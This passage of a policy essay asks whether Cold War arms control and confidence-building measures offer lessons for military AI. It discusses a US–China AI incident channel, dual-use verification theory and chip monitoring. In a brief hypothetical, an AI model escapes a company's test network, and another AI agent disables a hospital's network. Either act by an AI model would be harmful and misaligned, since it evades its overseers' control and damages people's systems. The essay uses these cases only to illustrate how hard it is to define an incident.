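Scharre went further in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article with Megan Lamberth, where they argue that the right steps now "can lay the groundwork" for later limits on military AI. They recommend building habits of cooperation by starting with measures that few governments would object to, and they consider an autonomous incidents agreement especially suitable. They caution that none of these steps guarantees success, but that each may make it more likely.

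They argue from history that one success in arms control makes the next easier. Ancient prohibitions on poison helped lead to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible, and American–Soviet agreements on strategic weapons fostered further agreements. These examples all begin with a restriction on weapons, rather than a hotline or a rule about how ships pass each other, so they do not show that an incidents agreement would lead to a treaty.

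Lamberth and Scharre rely less on confidence-building than on making AI easier to control. They call this the most important step for the United States and its allies, who would do it chiefly through their hold on the supply of advanced chips. The strategy, which includes holding back China's own production of such chips, might make a future agreement easier to enforce but is unlikely to make Beijing more trusting.

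The most ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards creating superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

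An appendix describes how governments could build up to this agreement in stages. Scher and colleagues call the full agreement an end goal and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Willing governments can use a staged plan to decide what to do first, but the plan is not evidence that the early stages would make reluctant governments willing, as they would have to if they were stepping stones.

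### When treaties are out of reach

After watching the war in Ukraine, Shugart considers successful arms control for uncrewed systems unlikely, so he recommends that American and allied defence officials concentrate on confidence-building measures. The CNAS study gives more detailed reasons for doubting arms control. Militaries already use weapons that select their own targets, such as Israel's Harpy, which can home in on electronic emissions. In a war, China and the United States would each try to cut the other's communications, so both want craft that can fight without a radio link. A ban on autonomy would also be hard to police, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical.

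Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US national laboratory, take a similar view of the present but are more hopeful about treaties. In their position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They present confidence-building as another tool from the Cold War.

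Fujimoto and Benz want technical preparation for treaties. They ask AI researchers to develop ways to verify what a military system can do. Their Cold War example is the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts developed equipment that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test exists for a dangerous AI model. They say the instability of the arms race led the superpowers to negotiate treaties, and they give the hotline no role.

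The argument that treaties are out of reach does not depend on the claim that Cold War confidence-building measures led to treaties, but it can make confidence-building sound easier than it is. Poor relations can block a hotline as well as a treaty. According to the CNAS study, successful measures are rare, and negotiating them can use up trust.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a measure of their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit, and American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

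The two governments announced the results in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange to take place by November. The next day China's State Council announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

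Neither announcement explained how the channel would work. On 10 November Bessent told a gala audience in New York that it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. He said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

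The lack of a reporting threshold matters more than the staffing. Under the 1971 accidents agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to report an accidental nuclear detonation, which neither could easily mistake for anything else. An AI incident is much harder to define. If a model escaped from a company's test network in California and did no damage abroad, American officials might see no reason to tell China, while Chinese officials might think they should have been told at once.

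Public reports also don't make clear whether the November exchange took place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent on 11 November as saying that the dialogue had begun, but EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure, not arms control. It would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. She is right about the category, but she defines such measures as voluntary and non-binding, and the hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea Agreement were both legally binding. The AI channel so far rests on two press announcements, so it is a weaker commitment than either of those agreements.

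Lonergan also points out that China worries about AI as a threat to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. The United States and China may therefore want warnings about different things. For example, the United States might want to hear about a model that attacks a power grid, and China about one that spreads political material the party wants to suppress.

Naval officers ran the 1972 incidents agreement, which helped keep it separate from other disputes. The first AI dialogue, by contrast, took place within trade negotiations under a Treasury secretary and a vice premier, so a dispute over tariffs or chip exports could interrupt the AI talks too.

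## Do the differences between AI and Cold War weapons break the analogy?

In a 2019 article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen, compared nuclear weapons with military AI and drew three lessons. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once governments build them into institutions. The second is that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce in ordinary operation. Maas therefore considers promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate.

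He acknowledges "key differences" between the two technologies and still calls the nuclear lessons essential for anyone pursuing arms control. But his lessons don't include the claim that hotlines or naval rules lead to treaties. His warning about accidents is a separate reason to support confidence-building measures, because if human supervision can't prevent every accident, governments will need a way to explain the ones that happen.

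Nuclear weapons are only one possible comparison for AI. Maas's 2023 review of AI metaphors includes fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. McNamara (2024) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that some welcome the nuclear comparison as a way to understand the competition over AI, while others call it an irrelevant distraction. How much a given difference weakens the analogy depends largely on whether it hinders a confidence-building measure, a treaty or both.

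### Counting software and telling it apart

Nobody can count software the way the superpowers counted missile silos by satellite. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by Horowitz and Kahn, adds that companies have commercial reasons to spread their models. It also argues that AI's strategic value is continuous, whereas a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once. Negotiators would struggle to agree where on a continuous scale to set a cap. These differences make a treaty harder, but they matter much less for a hotline or a naval rule, since neither limits numbers.

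AI also has many civilian uses, which is why Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity. But governments have limited many weapons even though nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some of these technologies are harder to limit than others.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory has two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian versions look alike, a government needs more information to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or about trade secrets.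 When both are true, governments will not accept the inspections that a treaty needs. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections are risky, but less necessary: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Inspections are necessary, and tolerable: nuclear material | Dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space weapons since 1970 |

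Their account adds a cause to the ones usually given for SALT, which is that missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The change made SALT I and SALT II easier to reach, although nobody had made it in order to build confidence.

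By contrast, the superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites served armies, shipping companies and surveyors. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. The last round failed despite good relations and a fresh precedent for inspection, in the same years that the two governments signed the INF Treaty and worked out START.

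Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. By their own scoring, 23 cases strongly support the theory and none contradicts it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same two people judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of the five is the motor vehicle, which probably few governments wanted to limit. Another is biotechnology, which did lead to a treaty, but that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification.

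They put AI in the dead zone because a program's purpose is hidden in its code and the same methods are used throughout the armed forces and the economy. This conclusion is an extrapolation, since their data leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as exactly that kind of technology. It is still reasonable, because the problems that made the anti-satellite talks fail seem at least as bad for software.

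Vaynman and Volpe advise managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A rule that drones keep their distance needs no inspector, because ships' crews can watch for violations. If two navies agreed instead to limit how well a drone's program could pick targets, an inspector would have to examine the program, and might learn how the rest of the fleet fights. Rules of conduct can therefore carry over from the Cold War more easily than weapons limits. The drawback, they admit, is that a government can respond only after a violation has done its damage.

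Even rules of conduct depend on knowing who broke them. A warship flies a flag, but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave no clear trace of who sent it. Karl Mueller makes a similar point about covert attacks on AI projects in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed would deal mostly with craft that people can see. An incident channel for software would depend far more on governments admitting responsibility.

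### Companies, speed and disagreement about the danger

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. The captains bound by the 1972 agreement worked for the governments that had signed it. But if an AI agent built by an American company disabled a Chinese hospital's network, the company might find out first and keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. The US government would then have nothing to report through its new channel to Beijing. How well the channel works will therefore depend on each country's rules for making companies report incidents.

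Private ownership of a technology has not prevented treaties. International inspectors visit commercial nuclear plants, and chemical companies accepted the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention after pressing for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, even see private ownership as an advantage because they expect companies to publicise their breakthroughs, which would let rival governments follow progress, though a visible commercial project could also hide a military one.

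The speed of AI development is mainly a problem for treaties. A limit on the computing power used to train a model weakens as programmers learn to get more from the same amount, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it. Rules of conduct last longer. For example, the rule against obstructing a carrier while it lands aircraft still applied after ships got better radar.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux and colleagues examine this problem in a 2025 RAND study of nuclear history, summarised in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Their main example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy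 the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means.

That argument concerns broad multilateral limits. Smaller measures can begin with less agreement. The US and Soviet navies, for example, only needed to agree that collisions were bad. But disagreement about the danger makes it harder to agree on a reporting threshold, which the US–China announcements lack.

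### Could chips make limits verifiable?

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives the best reply to the claim that nobody can verify an AI treaty. He concentrates on the specialised chips in large data centres, which are easier to track than algorithms or data. Under his proposal, governments would declare where the chips were, and each chip would carry a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of its activity. Inspectors would check that the chips were present and their mechanisms intact, and would use the logs to see whether anyone had trained a model against the rules.

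Baker then compares the likely objections with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- **Secrecy.** Data centre locations may be sensitive, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, crews put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.
- **Cost.** His rough estimate is that inspections would cost about as much as those under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or less, provided the rules covered only very large training runs.
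- **Lack of precedent.** Governments could start with a limited system and strengthen it later.

The last point comes closest to a sound stepping-stone argument for AI. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes began with research reactors and later covered every declared facility. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. The Stockholm inspections of 1986 would fit this pattern. But in each case the earlier step was itself a form of inspection. A hotline or a rule about how ships pass each other involves no inspection, so Baker's pattern gives no reason to expect either to lead to a treaty.

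The weak systems did not improve by themselves either. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to inspected ones. Investigators discovered how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then gave inspectors much wider powers. Baker advises writing flexible powers into the first agreement, so that governments can strengthen it quickly when they have a reason to.

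He is optimistic only if the methods can protect private data at an acceptable price and ordinary consumer chips don't offer a way round the rules. He also sets aside whether governments would want a treaty. Hatz reports two further problems from a 2024 study of computing power by Sastry and colleagues: chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on chips can't undo the release of a trained model. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips will remain the bottleneck if ever-larger training runs stop producing rapid breakthroughs.

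Later proposals have not removed these conditions. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also depends on monitoring chips. In a 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe try to get around the problem by proposing an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies, which would require military AI to carry watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow recognisable safety procedures. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. The idea follows from their theory, since it would move AI out of the dead zone by making military uses easier to tell apart from civilian ones. But a government could cheat by leaving the watermark off, and the others would still need a way to detect this.

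In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. For AI that is risky but easy to obtain, he suggests genetic engineering as a better model. A huge model in a data centre belongs in the first group, but the software in a small attack drone does not. Confidence-building measures for drones therefore concern a different kind of AI from the treaties that might be verified through chips. Even if governments operated uncrewed ships responsibly for years, they would gain little practice in inspecting data centres.

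Hatz offers the broadest defence of the nuclear analogy. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear history as a warning, as Boudreaux and colleagues do with the Baruch Plan, or to show that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. She also argues that we learn something useful when we find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

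She is right that critics can't dismiss the comparison just by listing differences. But her defence doesn't support using the Cold War to predict treaties. A warning can be valuable because the cases differ, but to predict AI treaties, the AI case has to share the conditions that produced treaties in the Cold War.

### A different rival

The United States now faces China, and the two countries already have a Cold War-style naval measure. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, provides for yearly meetings, working groups and special meetings on safety at sea, but it has no detailed rules for ships and aircraft like those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The agreement did not prevent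 the collision, and the two governments ended the crisis through ordinary diplomacy.

The meetings have also been easier to interrupt than the Soviet ones. The US Navy went to Moscow in 1980 despite the invasion of Afghanistan. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until April 2024.

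Chinese officials also object on principle. They have compared safety rules for American forces near China to a seat belt for a speeding driver, who may go faster because he feels protected. In their view, the safe course is for the surveillance flights to stop. The objection has some force for AI too. Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which spending on safety can increase overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. An incident channel could also increase risk if it made leaders feel they could manage any accident.

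The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, takes the opposite view and cites the maritime talks as evidence that narrow, regular meetings can last. The record is consistent with both views. The talks survived the 2001 collision and resumed after a break of nearly two years, but survival is a low standard for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous encounters.

AI may be a better subject for confidence-building measures between the United States and China than surveillance flights, which are mostly American. Both countries have advanced AI companies and networks that a runaway system could damage, so each is exposed to the other's accidents, much as the American and Soviet navies were in 1972. This shared risk improves the prospects for sharing warnings more than the prospects for a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms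 control until it had caught up with the United States, much as the Soviet Union had waited for parity in missiles.

### Cyber measures as a nearer test

Governments have already tried confidence-building for a digital technology. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin announced several ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The two countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Each government could ask about an attack through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the superpowers had agreed to set up in 1987. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council, and a working group would meet regularly.

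The United States suspended the working group in 2014 over Russia's actions in Ukraine. The communication links stayed in place, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used one to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. By then Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The links' designers had planned for incidents that one side might misread, but this operation was deliberate. New talks on ransomware began in 2021 and ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next year.

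No treaty limiting cyber weapons followed. Vaynman and Volpe classify them as a technology that governments considered limiting without reaching an agreement. The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, but it deals with criminals and the sharing of evidence and does not limit governments' own cyber weapons. The lack of a treaty fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but it also fits the common-cause reading, since relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed within a year of the 2013 announcement.

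A rule of conduct between the United States and China did somewhat better for a time. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and set up a hotline for complaints. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies, although the decline had started in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.
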